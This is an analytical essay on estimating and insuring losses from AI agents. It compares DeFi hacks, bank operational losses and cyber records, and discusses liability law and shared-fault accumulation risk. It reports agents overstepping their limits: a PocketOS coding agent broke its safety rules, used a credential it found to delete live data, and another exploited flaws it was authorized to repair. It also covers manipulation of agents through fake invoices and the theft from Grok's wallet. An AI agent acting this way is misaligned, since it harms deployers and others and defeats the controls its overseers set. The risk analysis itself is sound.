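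Suppose ten agents control $1 million in total, nine with $10,000 each and one with $910,000. Once a year, one of them loses everything it controls. The average loss is $100,000 if the cause is a mistake that is equally likely at each agent, but $910,000 if a thief picks the largest target. The loss formula multiplies averages, so it gives $100,000 in both cases, which is right for mistakes but about nine times too low for theft. The average loss from DeFi thefts is probably too high as an estimate of losses from agent errors, because thieves picked many of those targets for their size.

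An agent that handles more tasks has more chances to make a mistake, so the frequency of mistakes should depend more on the amount of work than on the amount of money. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers base premiums on how much a customer uses AI, as well as on its revenue or headcount. Mistakes can also destroy things that have no resale value, so the potential loss is larger than the amount a thief could take.

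Agent manipulation is closer to DeFi hacks because an attacker chooses the victim. But an attacker usually can't see the budget of a company's purchasing agent the way they can see the balance of a crypto wallet, so they may have to send the same fake invoice to thousands of companies and accept whatever payments result. Each agent could therefore face more attempts than a DeFi target does, while the typical successful attack could take less money.

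The same condition applies to agent-run attacks on DeFi, except that cheap AI makes smaller targets worth attacking. When an agent takes an unsanctioned action, no thief is choosing a rich target, so the size of the loss depends mainly on what the agent can access.

### What limits a single loss?

A flaw in a smart contract can cost no more than the contract's balance, whereas the damage an agent can do depends on which accounts, files and systems it has permission to change.

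When a coding agent deleted live data at PocketOS, it broke its written rules but did not exceed the access available to it. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the company had given the agent explicit safety rules. The agent ran into a credential problem in a test environment and found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file. The token allowed it to delete live data, and the cloud platform did not ask for confirmation.

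An estimate of exposure to unsanctioned actions has to include every credential the agent could find, as well as the tools the company deliberately connected. This makes the exposure larger than a list of those tools would suggest, and harder to measure than a DeFi protocol's balance.

*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) argues that insurers should ask what authority a company has delegated to an AI system, not just whether it uses AI. The same model may be a modest risk when it drafts text under supervision and a much larger one inside a payment system. Zhu expects greater autonomy to make claims more frequent and more severe.

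Spending limits can reduce the share of exposure lost, but a limit on each payment doesn't cap the total. An agent limited to $1,000 per payment can lose $320,000 in eight hours if it makes 40 bad payments an hour at that limit. A daily limit of $5,000 would stop it after five payments. After the theft from Grok's wallet, CryptoSlate recommended limits for each session and separate code outside the AI model to check the recipient and amount, which can still work when an attacker has fooled the model.

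A mistaken payment may be far below an agent's spending limit, but a thief who controls the agent will usually take everything the limit allows. Manipulation may therefore lose nearly the whole permitted amount, similar to the near-total losses common in DeFi.

A spending limit does not cap the harm an agent can do to other people. Trout and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which Wolf River Electric, a solar company, claims that false statements from Google's AI search feature cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. The feature did not control any of Wolf River's money. If a forecaster used an agent's budget as its exposure, a successful claim of this kind could be many times that exposure, and the loss formula would no longer guarantee a finite average.

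### One action, very different losses

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a unit of insurance that accounts for these differences. An insurer would assess each "customer-task-trace" episode instead of setting one price for an AI model. An episode consists of a customer, a type of task, and a trace, the log of the agent's messages and tool calls. Its record also includes the value of the task, the assets at risk, the cost of a human review and the expected insurance claim.

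Software first sorts the actions in the trace into classes, such as reading, writing, deleting and moving money. It then scores each action with a formula:

action risk = irreversibility × (weighted sum of scope, uncertainty, timing and attribution)

Scope is how much the action could affect, timing is where it comes in the task, and attribution is how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss. Everything else is multiplied by irreversibility, which is zero for an action that only reads a file, so such an action has a risk of zero. The default irreversibility is 0.10 for writing to a file with a saved version history, 0.60 for writing to one without, 0.90 for a completed financial transaction and 1.00 for permanent deletion.

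The last step combines these scores with the customer's circumstances. Xu and colleagues use four customer profiles:

| Customer profile | Average assets at risk | Weight for use in live systems | Assets × weight | Cost of one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only work | $2,000 | 0.05 | $100 | $20 |
| Customer support | $12,000 | 0.45 | $5,400 | $45 |
| Software company | $35,000 | 0.35 | $12,250 | $80 |
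| Financial operations | $250,000 | 0.65 | $162,500 | $220 |

Multiplying the assets by the weight roughly estimates what a bad action could cost. By that estimate, the same write command puts 1,625 times as much at risk in financial operations as in read-only work. A $220 review could easily be worthwhile for the customer using an agent for financial operations, while even a $20 review might be too expensive for the customer using one for read-only work.

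In a worked example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates and then changes records in a live database. Eight of its ten actions are reads, tests or checks. The estimated probability of a loss rises from 5.9% to 22.6% when the agent changes the database. With $29,200 at stake and a final probability of 22.1%, the expected loss is $6,453. The same command would put almost nothing at risk on a disposable copy of the database. An insurer could therefore require approval before the agent changes the live database and let it do the rest alone.

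These dollar amounts are illustrative. Insurers have no history of settled claims for AI agents, so Xu and colleagues set the losses from scenarios, using public incidents as a guide. Their default formula also gives a 4.7% chance of loss to an agent that has only read files, which the method treats as harmless. With the same $29,200 at stake, the expected loss would be about $1,400.

In a simulated portfolio, using traces reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 an episode. This headline result is also less impressive than it looks, because the traces were bound to be informative. The simulation generated each one from the same hidden failure probability that determined the correct price. On 5,000 real coding traces, the risk score ranked failures only moderately well, scoring 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

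An expert review accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the reasoning behind the labels but not the size of the losses. A separate test used 1,000 real traces, all from coding agents, and only 41 had the financial profile, where the largest losses are likely. The method also requires a defined role with fixed permissions, so it does not cover general-purpose agents.

A single loss rate for all agents will be wrong for most of them, even if the simulated amounts are inaccurate. In the simulation, a single price overcharged low-exposure customers by $17,000 to $20,000 an episode and undercharged some financial customers by up to $55,000. Applying one DeFi loss rate to every agent would create a similar problem, so a forecaster should at least separate agents by what they can change.

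### Does the same failure happen every time?

An attacker can rehearse a theft from a smart contract on a copy of the blockchain and then take the money on the first real attempt. Agents behave less predictably than smart contracts, so tricking one may take several attempts, and someone may notice the failed ones.

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and q the chance that the company notices a failed attempt and blocks the attacker. If attempts are independent and the attacker keeps trying, the chance of succeeding before being blocked is:

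p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and the company notices 5% of failed attempts, the attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being noticed. If the company notices only 1% of failures, that chance rises to about 50%, and if nobody is watching, the attacker eventually succeeds. An agent that can be manipulated only some of the time is therefore manipulated less often only if the company monitors failed attempts. DeFi hack rates could be too high an estimate for a well-monitored agent but about right for one that strangers can test all day.

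Because agents err inconsistently, their errors tend to cause many small losses. If an agent pays 20,000 invoices a year, gets 0.1% of them wrong, and loses $500 each time, the company has about 20 losses a year, or $10,000 in total, and will have a fair idea of the rate within months. A flawed smart contract may lose nothing for years and then lose everything in a minute. Agent errors should therefore happen more often than DeFi losses, but each should take a smaller share of the funds at risk.

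Some agent errors repeat. If a company's instructions contain the wrong exchange rate, the agent may miscalculate every foreign invoice until someone notices. Such an error resembles a flaw in a smart contract more than an occasional slip, and the loss depends on how quickly the company checks its accounts. A fault in a model that many companies share can repeat in the same way.

Inconsistent behavior also makes incidents harder to investigate. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li writes as an insurance actuary about an agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. It was hard to establish what the agent had done and why, because agents leave sparse records and their behavior varies. Investigators of a DeFi theft can replay the exact transaction, but a company whose agent takes an unsanctioned action may be unable to reproduce the failure,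 and so cannot be sure that it has fixed the cause.

The difference matters little for agent-run attacks. An attacker's agent may fail most of the time, but it can try again for a few dollars, and once it finds a flaw in a contract, the exploit works as reliably as it would for a human thief.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

In DeFi, depositors usually bear the first loss, as they did in about 92% of the events Bundi identified. With agents, the first candidate to bear it is usually the deployer, the company that puts the agent into use.

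PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket after his grandmother's death and claim a discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in February 2024.

No jurisdiction treats an AI agent as a legal person, according to Li. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an AI agent cannot owe anyone a duty, so the duty has to fall on someone else. It concludes that, under Indian law, an order binds the deployer if placing it was within the scope of the agent's job. A company whose purchasing agent orders 1,000 printers instead of 10 may therefore have to pay for all of them, unless the supplier agrees to cancel.

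Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame someone else, so the law does not make companies liable for everything their agents do.

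Liability is harder to assign when an agent takes actions nobody sanctioned. Negligence normally requires a failure to take reasonable care, and the lawyer Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether that test is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites published cases of agents exceeding their instructions and argues that deployers now know, or ought to know, that this can happen. If courts agree, each new incident will make it harder for companies to argue that later losses were unforeseeable.

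*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains why existing law works better for simple tools than for autonomous agents. Courts can usually assign responsibility if the user controls the output or the developer could foresee the harm. For example, someone who uses ChatGPT to draft a contract will probably be liable for errors in it. An autonomous agent can weaken both grounds, because the user doesn't choose each step and the developer doesn't know every system the agent will have access to.

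### Can the deployer pass the loss on?

A deployer may try to recover money from the company that built the agent. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a claim proceed that Workday's screening software had discriminated against job applicants while acting as employers' agent. The ruling shows that courts may hold a software supplier responsible as well as its customer. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two other grounds for claims against developers, defective products and unjustly made profits, but notes that no established doctrine covers failures by autonomous agents.

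Contracts often leave the deployer with the loss. Xu and colleagues observe that AI providers commonly refuse responsibility for consequential damages, such as the business a company loses during an outage. A provider might refund a month's subscription after its agent deletes a database worth thousands of times as much.

Recent cases against Google are only indirect evidence about agent losses. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defense that users can check them. In July, a US judge refused to dismiss activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false AI statements but did not find Google liable (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Google provided both the AI and the service in these cases, so they don't establish who pays when a customer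 connects Google's model to the customer's own payment system.

US regulators also want to hold companies responsible for their agents. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that an agent is a tool and that existing law applies. Brinsa notes that his view is not a court ruling. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan also reports law professor Paul Ohm's testimony that hacking laws fit agents poorly because they require intentional access. If an agent breaks into another company's systems without anyone intending it, the victim may have to rely on other laws to recover its losses.

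Insurance may not cover losses that an agent causes. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* gives the example of an agent that a company allows onto its network to repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through connected systems and exposes private data. A cyber policy that covers "unauthorized access" might not apply, because the company had authorized the agent to be there. Other policies might cover the loss, or none might.

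Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in policies that neither mentioned nor priced it. Insurers have begun to add exclusions, so a loss covered one year may not be covered the next.

Even an insured company can keep much of the loss. The claim formula that Xu and colleagues use is approximately:

insurer's payment = attribution × (1 − customer's share) × the smaller of (loss − deductible) and the policy limit

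Suppose an agent causes a $100,000 loss under a policy with a $10,000 deductible, a $50,000 limit and a 20% customer co-payment. With clear evidence, the insurer pays 80% of $50,000, or $40,000. If poor records halve the attribution score, it pays $20,000.

Liability and insurance, like compensation in DeFi, change one company's recovery factor but not the total loss. Liability can also raise a deployer's gross loss, because the deployer may owe compensation for harm to customers and strangers. DeFi figures omit most of this compensation, so they are likely to understate what an agent's error could cost its deployer. When an agent carries out an attack, the victim often has little chance of collecting from the thief, much as in DeFi.

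Making deployers pay for the damage their agents cause may also reduce losses. *The Agent Economy* (2026) considers making whoever runs a blockchain-based agent fully liable for it, but objects that these sponsors would keep tight control and limit what agents can do. That tighter control would also lower exposure to losses. The paper favors moving gradually toward insurance and toward agents that post cryptocurrency as security for damages. But a $10,000 deposit would be little help to someone with a $1 million loss unless another party also had to pay.

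### How quickly does the system change?

Many DeFi contracts keep the same code for years because their design prevents their owners from replacing it. A flaw can therefore remain until someone finds it, but forecasters also know that past losses came from code much like the code still in use. An agent's model, instructions and permissions, however, can all change during a single insurance policy. Trout and colleagues expect a customer's risk to change materially between the start of a policy and its renewal, and say that usage often jumps when a company moves from a trial to regular operations.

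Data on AI incidents show how misleading an old incident rate could be. From 2023 to 2025, an index of incidents involving advanced AI grew by about 100% a year, while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of usage, the frequency term in the loss formula, therefore fell by about 56% a year, but the number of incidents still doubled each year because usage, the exposure term, grew so quickly. A forecaster who updated only the frequency would have predicted fewer incidents, and one who updated only the exposure would have predicted growth of about 350% a year.

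These indexes are weak evidence about agents in particular. They combine many kinds of AI use and harm, including deliberate misuse, and Trout and colleagues say the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs the study's lead author, produced the analysis and has an interest in showing that AI is insurable.

Updates can raise or lower the frequency of errors. They can also stop a known trick from working, which should make manipulation less profitable for attackers who have spent time developing that trick. But when Bankr rewrote its payment agent, it removed the rule that would have blocked the theft from Grok's wallet. Bankr added a stronger block after the theft. A yearly average would hide both changes, since the risk may have been low before the rewrite, briefly high, and then low again.

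Better models are more likely to make agent-run attacks more frequent, at least until defenders use those models to repair old code. Unsanctioned actions are dangerous mainly because companies keep giving agents wider access. An agent could become more reliable and still cause larger losses because it can reach more systems.

### A crypto wallet and a piece of bad advice

The case for using DeFi as a reference class is strongest for agents with crypto wallets. Anyone can see a wallet's balance and decide to target it, and the balance limits what a thief can take directly. CryptoSlate contrasts such an agent with a customer-service agent that sends a bad email, which creates a problem for staff to review. A completed crypto transfer is much harder to undo.

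For this kind of agent, a forecaster could start with the shares of funds lost and recovered in DeFi. Such agents may be harder to count than it seems, because Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that uses its service. The share lost may be lower than in DeFi, because Bankr offers a read-only mode and lists of approved recipients. A stranger has little to gain from attacking a wallet that can pay only three known suppliers.

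The comparison with DeFi is weakest for an office agent that gives bad advice. There may be no thief and no pool of money, and nothing is lost until somebody acts on the advice. Moffatt could not have lost more than the price of his ticket. If a chatbot gave the same wrong answer to 5,000 customers and the company owed each of them $200, it would owe $1 million in total. The loss depends on how many people rely on the advice and what they do with it, and data on DeFi hacks offer no useful figure for either.

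When the match with DeFi is poor, a loss rate from DeFi would be little better than a guess. Losses could still be large, since one wrong clause in a contract could cost more than a purchasing agent's entire annual budget.

Most purchasing and coding agents fall between these two cases. The table below shows whether each condition would probably raise or lower losses relative to a forecast that copies DeFi's figures. These are judgments, since no one has measured the effects.

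| Loss channel | Target selection | Limit on one loss | Repeatability | Who pays | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent error | Average loss lower, because no one seeks the richest target | Share lost lower with spending limits; exposure higher for data and harm to others | Frequency higher, share lost lower | Deployer's gross loss higher; insurance may return part | Frequency can rise or fall with each update |
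| Agent manipulation | Close to DeFi for visible wallets; average loss lower when budgets are hidden | Share lost close to DeFi, up to the agent's limit | Frequency lower if the company notices failed attempts | Usually the deployer; recovery depends on the payment and policy | Frequency falls when updates block a trick, rises when they remove a safeguard |
| Agent-run attack | Close to DeFi, with higher frequency for small targets | Close to DeFi when the target is a protocol | Little change | Usually the victim, with low recovery | Frequency higher as models improve, until defenders catch up |
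| Unsanctioned agent action | Average loss lower unless the agent has broad access | Exposure higher, because it includes credentials the agent can find | Frequency hard to estimate, because failures are hard to reproduce | Unsettled between deployer and developer; cyber cover uncertain | Exposure higher as companies widen permissions |

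## Could one fault cause losses at many agents at once?

A loss rate per agent doesn't show whether losses will come one at a time or all together. A common-cause failure is one fault that produces losses in many systems at once. Suppose hackers have a 2% chance of breaking into each of ten protocols in a year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that hackers break into all ten in the same year is about one in 100 quadrillion. If half of each protocol's risk comes from code that all ten share, the chance is about 1%. The expected number of break-ins is 0.2 a year in both cases.

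### One flaw on six blockchains

In November 2025, an attacker stole $128 million from Balancer by exploiting the same contracts on six blockchains: Ethereum, Arbitrum, Base, Polygon, Sonic and OP Mainnet. CryptoSlate's *DeFi’s old hack vectors are fading* describes the flaw as a rounding error in the pools' arithmetic. Eleven audits had missed it. The attacker moved token balances to a point where the rounding went wrong, then chained trades together until the tiny errors added up to enough to drain the pools. The theft took less than half an hour. Spreading a deposit across Balancer's pools on all six blockchains would have given little protection.

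Loss records capture this kind of common cause fairly well. Immunefi counts the combined loss from the Balancer theft as one large event in its industry totals, and Bundi's rule for merging records with similar names and dates should do the same. If six separate companies had run the same code under different names, the records would instead show six hacks, with no sign of their shared cause.

### How the KelpDAO loss reached lenders

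Losses can also spread from one protocol to another. KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token backed by deposits of ether. In April 2026, a thief used a forged message to release 116,500 rsETH from KelpDAO's bridge. The message worked because the bridge required approval from only one verifier. According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)*, the thief deposited 89,567 of these tokens with Aave as collateral and borrowed about $193 million, almost all of it in ether.

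*When the Peg Breaks* (Li and Xu, 2026) puts the final loss at $195.3 million, all of it borne by Aave depositors who had supplied ether-based tokens, not rsETH. People who held rsETH had no lasting loss, because recovered tokens restored its backing.

Just after the theft, Aave did not know how much of the loss it would bear. It estimated $123.7 million of bad debt if KelpDAO spread the shortfall over every rsETH token, and $230.1 million if only tokens outside Ethereum bore it. In the second case, bad debt would have equaled 71% of the ether deposited with Aave on the Mantle blockchain. Aave's ether pools on five blockchains were soon fully lent out, so depositors could not withdraw. Immunefi reports that users withdrew $13 billion from DeFi within 48 hours, about 45 times the amount stolen, though these withdrawals were not themselves losses.

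Li and Xu find the same pattern elsewhere. They examined 15 cases between August 2023 and August 2026 in which a token fell below its intended value while lending markets kept pricing it higher. Losses came to $686.8 million, and 66% fell on lenders who had never held the token. If a market still values a token at $1 and lends 90 cents against it when it trades at 60 cents, anyone can buy the token, borrow 90 cents and never repay. The lenders lose 30 cents per token. The KelpDAO thief had paid nothing for the tokens, so could profit even before the price fell.

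A loss can scare depositors away from funds that were not exposed to it. After a stablecoin called msUSD collapsed in June 2026, every lending fund under one manager lost deposits, though only one of them was exposed to msUSD. Together, the funds lost 65% of their deposits within ten days.

The KelpDAO theft could also have caused losses at many more applications. KelpDAO's bridge used a messaging system called LayerZero and relied on a single verifier to check its messages. Immunefi says 47% of the applications on LayerZero had the same setup. If many of them used the same verifier, a thief who broke into it could have forged messages to all of them.

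### What models of independent losses miss

Bundi's model allows for busy and quiet months, but it draws the size of each loss separately and simulates one sector at a time. If protocols holding half of lending's $66.8 billion shared a flaw in their code, about $33 billion could be at risk, nearly three times the model's cap on a single lending loss.

Losses that spread from one sector to another are harder to represent. A bridge theft that ends as a loss for lenders still counts as one event in one sector, so a lender looking only at lending figures could miss it. Adding Bundi's 99.9% annual losses for all seven sectors gives about $56 billion, but this amounts to assuming that all the sectors have their worst year at the same time. Treating the sectors as independent should give a much smaller total, and six years of data are too few to choose between these assumptions.

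These gaps matter less for the expected annual loss, because the totals already include past shared losses. They matter most for very bad years, when several protocols could fail together.

### What do agents share?

Agents at unrelated companies may run on the same model, use the same tools and follow the same standard instructions. Suppose a software company sells a purchasing agent to 3,000 customers, with a built-in instruction to trust any email that quotes a valid order number. A thief who discovers this can try the same trick on all 3,000, and the customers may not know that they have anything in common.

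Insurers call the build-up of linked losses across their customers accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues describe six sources of it for agents:

| What agents share | What could go wrong | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A faulty update or a withdrawn model affects every agent that uses it | In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more flattering, then reversed the change a week later |
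| Application or tool | One bug reaches all of a developer's customers | A flaw affecting all agents on Salesforce's Agentforce could have exposed customer data |
| Cloud provider | An outage stops many agents together | Three companies supply about 60% of the cloud services agents run on |
| Weaknesses common to the technology | One trick works on many models, or a malicious instruction spreads between agents | Demonstrations, with no major loss |
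| Contact with other agents | Agents react to one another in a damaging loop | Short-lived odd behavior, with no catastrophic loss |
| Legal rules | One court ruling makes many companies liable | Unexpected legal changes contributed to a liability insurance crisis in the 1980s |

Most of the technical evidence consists of near misses. Trout and colleagues note that security researchers found most of the known flaws before anyone exploited them at scale. They give no probabilities or loss amounts for their scenarios and ask risk modelers to supply them. The scenarios therefore show how losses could be linked, but an insurer could not use them to set a price.

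Agent-run attacks can have a common cause even when the victims don't use agents. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI and the law*, discuss a ransomware attack that the security company Sysdig attributes to an AI agent. The agent got in through passwords that nobody had changed and a flaw that already had a fix. Many other systems share these weaknesses, so an attacker could cheaply repeat the attack against thousands of them at once. That is a problem for insurers, who rely on losses being mostly independent.

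### Where does the 80% figure come from?

Trout and colleagues say that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. Their main source, Menlo Ventures' 2025 report on companies' use of generative AI, puts Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%, for a total of 88%.

Those percentages are estimated shares of company spending on access to language models, not of deployed agents. A company that runs a cheap open model adds little to total spending, so the three providers' share of deployments could be lower. Only 16% of the companies' deployments in Menlo's data were true agents. The estimates rely partly on a November 2025 survey of 495 U.S. decision-makers, and Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, the largest provider in its figures.

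Other evidence also points to high concentration. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 prominent general-purpose agents and found that nearly all relied on models from the same three companies. But this counts every product equally, regardless of how many customers it has. Langfuse (2025), which makes monitoring software for AI applications, put the three providers' combined share at 75.7% in September 2025. It gave OpenAI 55.3% and Anthropic 7.3%, so its figures differ sharply from Menlo's on which provider is largest.

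Trout and colleagues themselves say that nobody systematically tracks the share of agents that rely on the same three providers, so "over 80%" is best read as a rough sign of concentration. The figure also overstates how many agents one fault would affect, since a fault at one provider affects only that provider's customers. On Menlo's figures, no provider receives more than 40% of spending, and a single fault would probably affect less than that because each provider offers several models that can fail in different ways.

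### Why insuring more agents doesn't remove the risk

Xu and colleagues show why covering more customers stops making an insurer's average loss more predictable when agents share a fault. They write the loss on each insured task as:

Yᵢ = (1 − Z) × Yᵢ(ordinary) + Z × Yᵢ(shared)

- Yᵢ is the loss on item i, which can be one agent's loss for a year.
- Z is 1 if the shared fault strikes and 0 if it does not. It has the same value for every agent.
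- Yᵢ(ordinary) is the agent's loss when there is no shared fault.
- Yᵢ(shared) is its loss when the fault strikes.

Let q be the probability that Z is 1, and let D be the amount by which the fault raises the average loss per agent. As the number of agents grows, their separate ups and downs cancel out. What remains is uncertainty about whether the fault strikes, and the variance of the average loss tends to:

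q × (1 − q) × D²

If q is 1% and D is $50,000, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) stays near $4,975 per agent. The table below also assumes that each agent's separate losses have a standard deviation of $20,000.

| Agents insured | Standard deviation of average loss, no shared fault | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $20,609 |
| 100 | $2,000 | $5,362 |
| 10,000 | $200 | $4,979 |
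| 1,000,000 | $20 | $4,975 |

For 10,000 agents, the fault adds only $5 million a year to the expected loss but costs $500 million when it strikes.

This makes the 99.9% annual loss very sensitive to q. With q at 1%, that figure includes the full $500 million. If q were 0.05%, the fault would occur less than once in a thousand years and the figure could exclude it, although the insurer would still owe $500 million when it happened.

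Using several providers helps. Suppose the agents are divided according to Menlo's shares, each provider has an independent 1% chance of a fault, and the remaining 12% of agents have no shared fault. The standard deviation then falls from $4,975 to about $2,620. But this benefit disappears if one trick works on all three providers' models.

Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers must deal with shared faults separately, through policy limits, exclusions, reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or government support. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers now rely mainly on exclusions and on limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

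### What limits a shared fault?

Agents with the same fault can lose very different amounts if their permissions differ. Suppose a faulty update makes agents accept false bank details. An agent that only reads documents loses nothing. If one agent in five can make payments and each of these loses $50,000, D is only $10,000 and the standard deviation falls to about $995.

Staged updates can reduce D too. If a provider gives an update to 2% of its customers first and notices the fault before updating the rest, the average loss across all customers falls from $50,000 to $1,000. This works best for faults that show up quickly, and would do little against a weakness that stays hidden until an attacker uses it everywhere on the same day.

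Providers can also switch a model off or return to an older version, whereas Balancer's team could not pause some of its older pools. But someone has to notice the problem first, and an agent can delete a database in seconds. Switching off a widely used model also stops work at every company that depends on it, which can itself cause losses.

Trout and colleagues say most application developers keep a backup model from another provider ready. That should shorten an outage, but it cannot undo payments a faulty agent has made. If thousands of companies switch at once, they could also overload the second provider.

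Automatic limits may be the most dependable protection. Aave limits how much rsETH its Ethereum market will accept. Li and Xu found that the KelpDAO thief reached this limit about 15 minutes after the theft, which soon stopped further borrowing there. Aave's emergency team did not begin freezing rsETH until about 85 minutes after the theft. A daily spending limit on each agent would work similarly if the shared fault could not switch it off.

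### Why separate hacks can't supply q

DeFi's 1,075 loss events tell us a lot about how often individual protocols lose money but very little about q, because independent faults and a few shared ones could produce the same number of losses. In the example of the ten protocols, a long record with the expected number of break-ins would fit either explanation unless it also showed which break-ins had the same cause.

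More hacks over the same period would not solve the problem, because each year provides only one observation of whether a particular shared fault causes losses, however many agents are running. If six years passed without such losses, a forecaster could rule out only annual probabilities above about 39% at the 95% confidence level. If the true annual probability were 1%, six years would pass without such losses 94% of the time.

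DeFi's shared losses are also a poor guide to how likely shared losses are among agents. The Balancer hack shows that copied code can fail everywhere at once, but knowing the chance of a rounding error in a smart contract does little to help estimate the chance that a model update makes agents pay the wrong people.

Model providers could supply better evidence by publishing every serious fault, reversed update and outage, along with how many customers it affected and how long it took to fix. Each update is a separate chance for something to go wrong, so counting faults across hundreds of updates would be more informative than counting them across a few years. Older updates would still be an imperfect guide because the models and the testing change.

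Near misses could help estimate the risk from attackers. Suppose researchers find four serious shared flaws a year, and attackers exploit one in 200 such flaws before a fix is in place. Then q is about 2% a year. Both numbers are invented, but security teams could start collecting the real ones now, before a large loss.

Insurers also need to know which customers the same fault would affect. They could record each agent's model, version, main tools, cloud provider and permissions. Testers could then give the same faulty update or malicious message to copies of many agents and count how many fail. This would help estimate D, but not how often a real fault gets through.

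Until such records exist, forecasters will have to estimate q largely from expert judgment. Trout and colleagues find some encouragement in nuclear insurance. They say insurers rated nuclear risks accurately by the 1970s despite having little loss data, probably in part because their engineers inspected the plants. The comparison holds only if model providers give insurers similar access. A forecaster can also show results for several values of q, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%. For 10,000 agents with a D of $50,000, these values add $0.5 million, $5 million and $25 million to the expected annual loss. If the fault strikes, the loss is $500 million in every case.

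## Do other loss histories fit agents better?

Most agents work inside companies, where the likely losses are wrong payments, fraud, deleted data and outages. Banks, trading firms and cyber insurers have dealt with such losses for decades. Their records may be a better guide than DeFi hacks to some kinds of agent loss, although each set of records has gaps.

### Banks: errors, fraud and failed systems

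Banks use the term "operational loss" for money lost through failed processes, people or systems, or through outside events. These losses are probably the closest match for agent errors, because an agent that pays invoices does a job that bank staff also do. They also include losses from a human version of unsanctioned action, in which a rogue trader breaks limits and hides the results. One such case cost the US bank Allfirst $691 million.

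In 2002 the Basel Committee, which sets international rules for banks, began collecting data on more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks. Moscadelli, in *The modelling of operational risk*, sorted the losses into eight business lines and fitted the same type of curve that Bundi later used for DeFi. The tail index ξ ranged from 0.85 to 1.39. It was above 1 in six lines, including trading and payments, so the fitted losses in those lines have no finite mean. However, *Infinite-mean models in risk management* notes that ξ was above 1 by a statistically significant margin in only two of the six.

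These estimates are still much more precise than those for DeFi. If the largest 5% of losses formed the tail, an average business line would have about 290 tail losses, compared with 20 for bridges. The standard error of ξ would then be about 0.13, versus 0.64 for bridges.

A large sample of losses can still be a poor match for agents. Moscadelli grouped losses by business line, so the tail for payments combines typing mistakes with fraud and computer failures. Operational losses also include a $250 million settlement that Merrill Lynch paid over gender discrimination. A forecaster of agent errors would do better to fit a separate curve to only the failures of execution and process, which the Basel Committee treats as one of seven event types.

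Loss rates don't transfer well even from one bank to another. In a later survey, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) found that the frequency of losses of €20,000 or more varied significantly between regions after adjusting for banks' size. The typical Japanese bank had far fewer of these losses than banks elsewhere. Differences in reporting could explain some of the gap, but they would also be a problem for a company that used a bank's error rate for its agents.

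### Why regulators gave up banks' own models

Under Basel II, the rules that followed the 2002 survey, the simplest way for a bank to cover operational risk was to hold capital equal to 15% of its average annual gross income. With regulators' approval, banks could instead use their own models to estimate a loss so large that they would expect to exceed it in only one year in 1,000. The Basel Committee abolished that option in December 2017. Capital had proved too low at some banks during the financial crisis, and the losses, many of them from misconduct, were hard to model. Banks also used such different methods that their results were hard to compare.

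The choice of tail has little effect on the median tail loss but a large effect on extreme losses. Suppose two banks have a scale β of $1 million, but one estimates ξ at 0.85 and the other at 1.39, the two ends of Moscadelli's range. Their median tail losses are similar, at $0.9 million and $1.2 million above the threshold. The loss that only one tail event in 1,000 exceeds is $416 million for the first bank and $10.6 billion for the second.

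In *Quantifying Regulatory Capital for Operational Risk*, written while Basel II was still a proposal, Embrechts, Furrer and Kaufmann warned that operational losses barely fit the assumptions behind such models. The standard method treats losses as independent draws from one unchanging distribution, but that distribution can change when a bank merges with a rival or replaces its payment system. Companies change their agents much more often than banks make changes like these.

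The regulators kept using loss data. Before the reform was final, Moscadelli (2016) explained that collecting losses would remain a basic component of the new standard method. The method multiplies a bank's average annual losses over ten years by a fixed factor, so it uses past losses without fitting a tail to them. Bundi's 99.9% loss estimates for DeFi rely on the kind of extrapolation that the Basel Committee abandoned, and on far fewer losses than large banks had.

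### Cyberattacks on companies

Records of cyberattacks suit cases where someone manipulates an agent or an agent attacks a company. In these attacks, the attacker usually can't see how much money the victim has. The losses also include the cost of investigations, downtime and legal claims, which DeFi records mostly omit.

Cyber losses appear to have a very heavy tail. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* cites work by Eling and Wirfs (2019) that implies a ξ of about 1.6, close to the estimates for DeFi's heaviest-tailed sectors. With that ξ, the excess surpassed by one tail loss in 1,000 is about 40 times the excess surpassed by one in 100, compared with about six times for DeFi lending.

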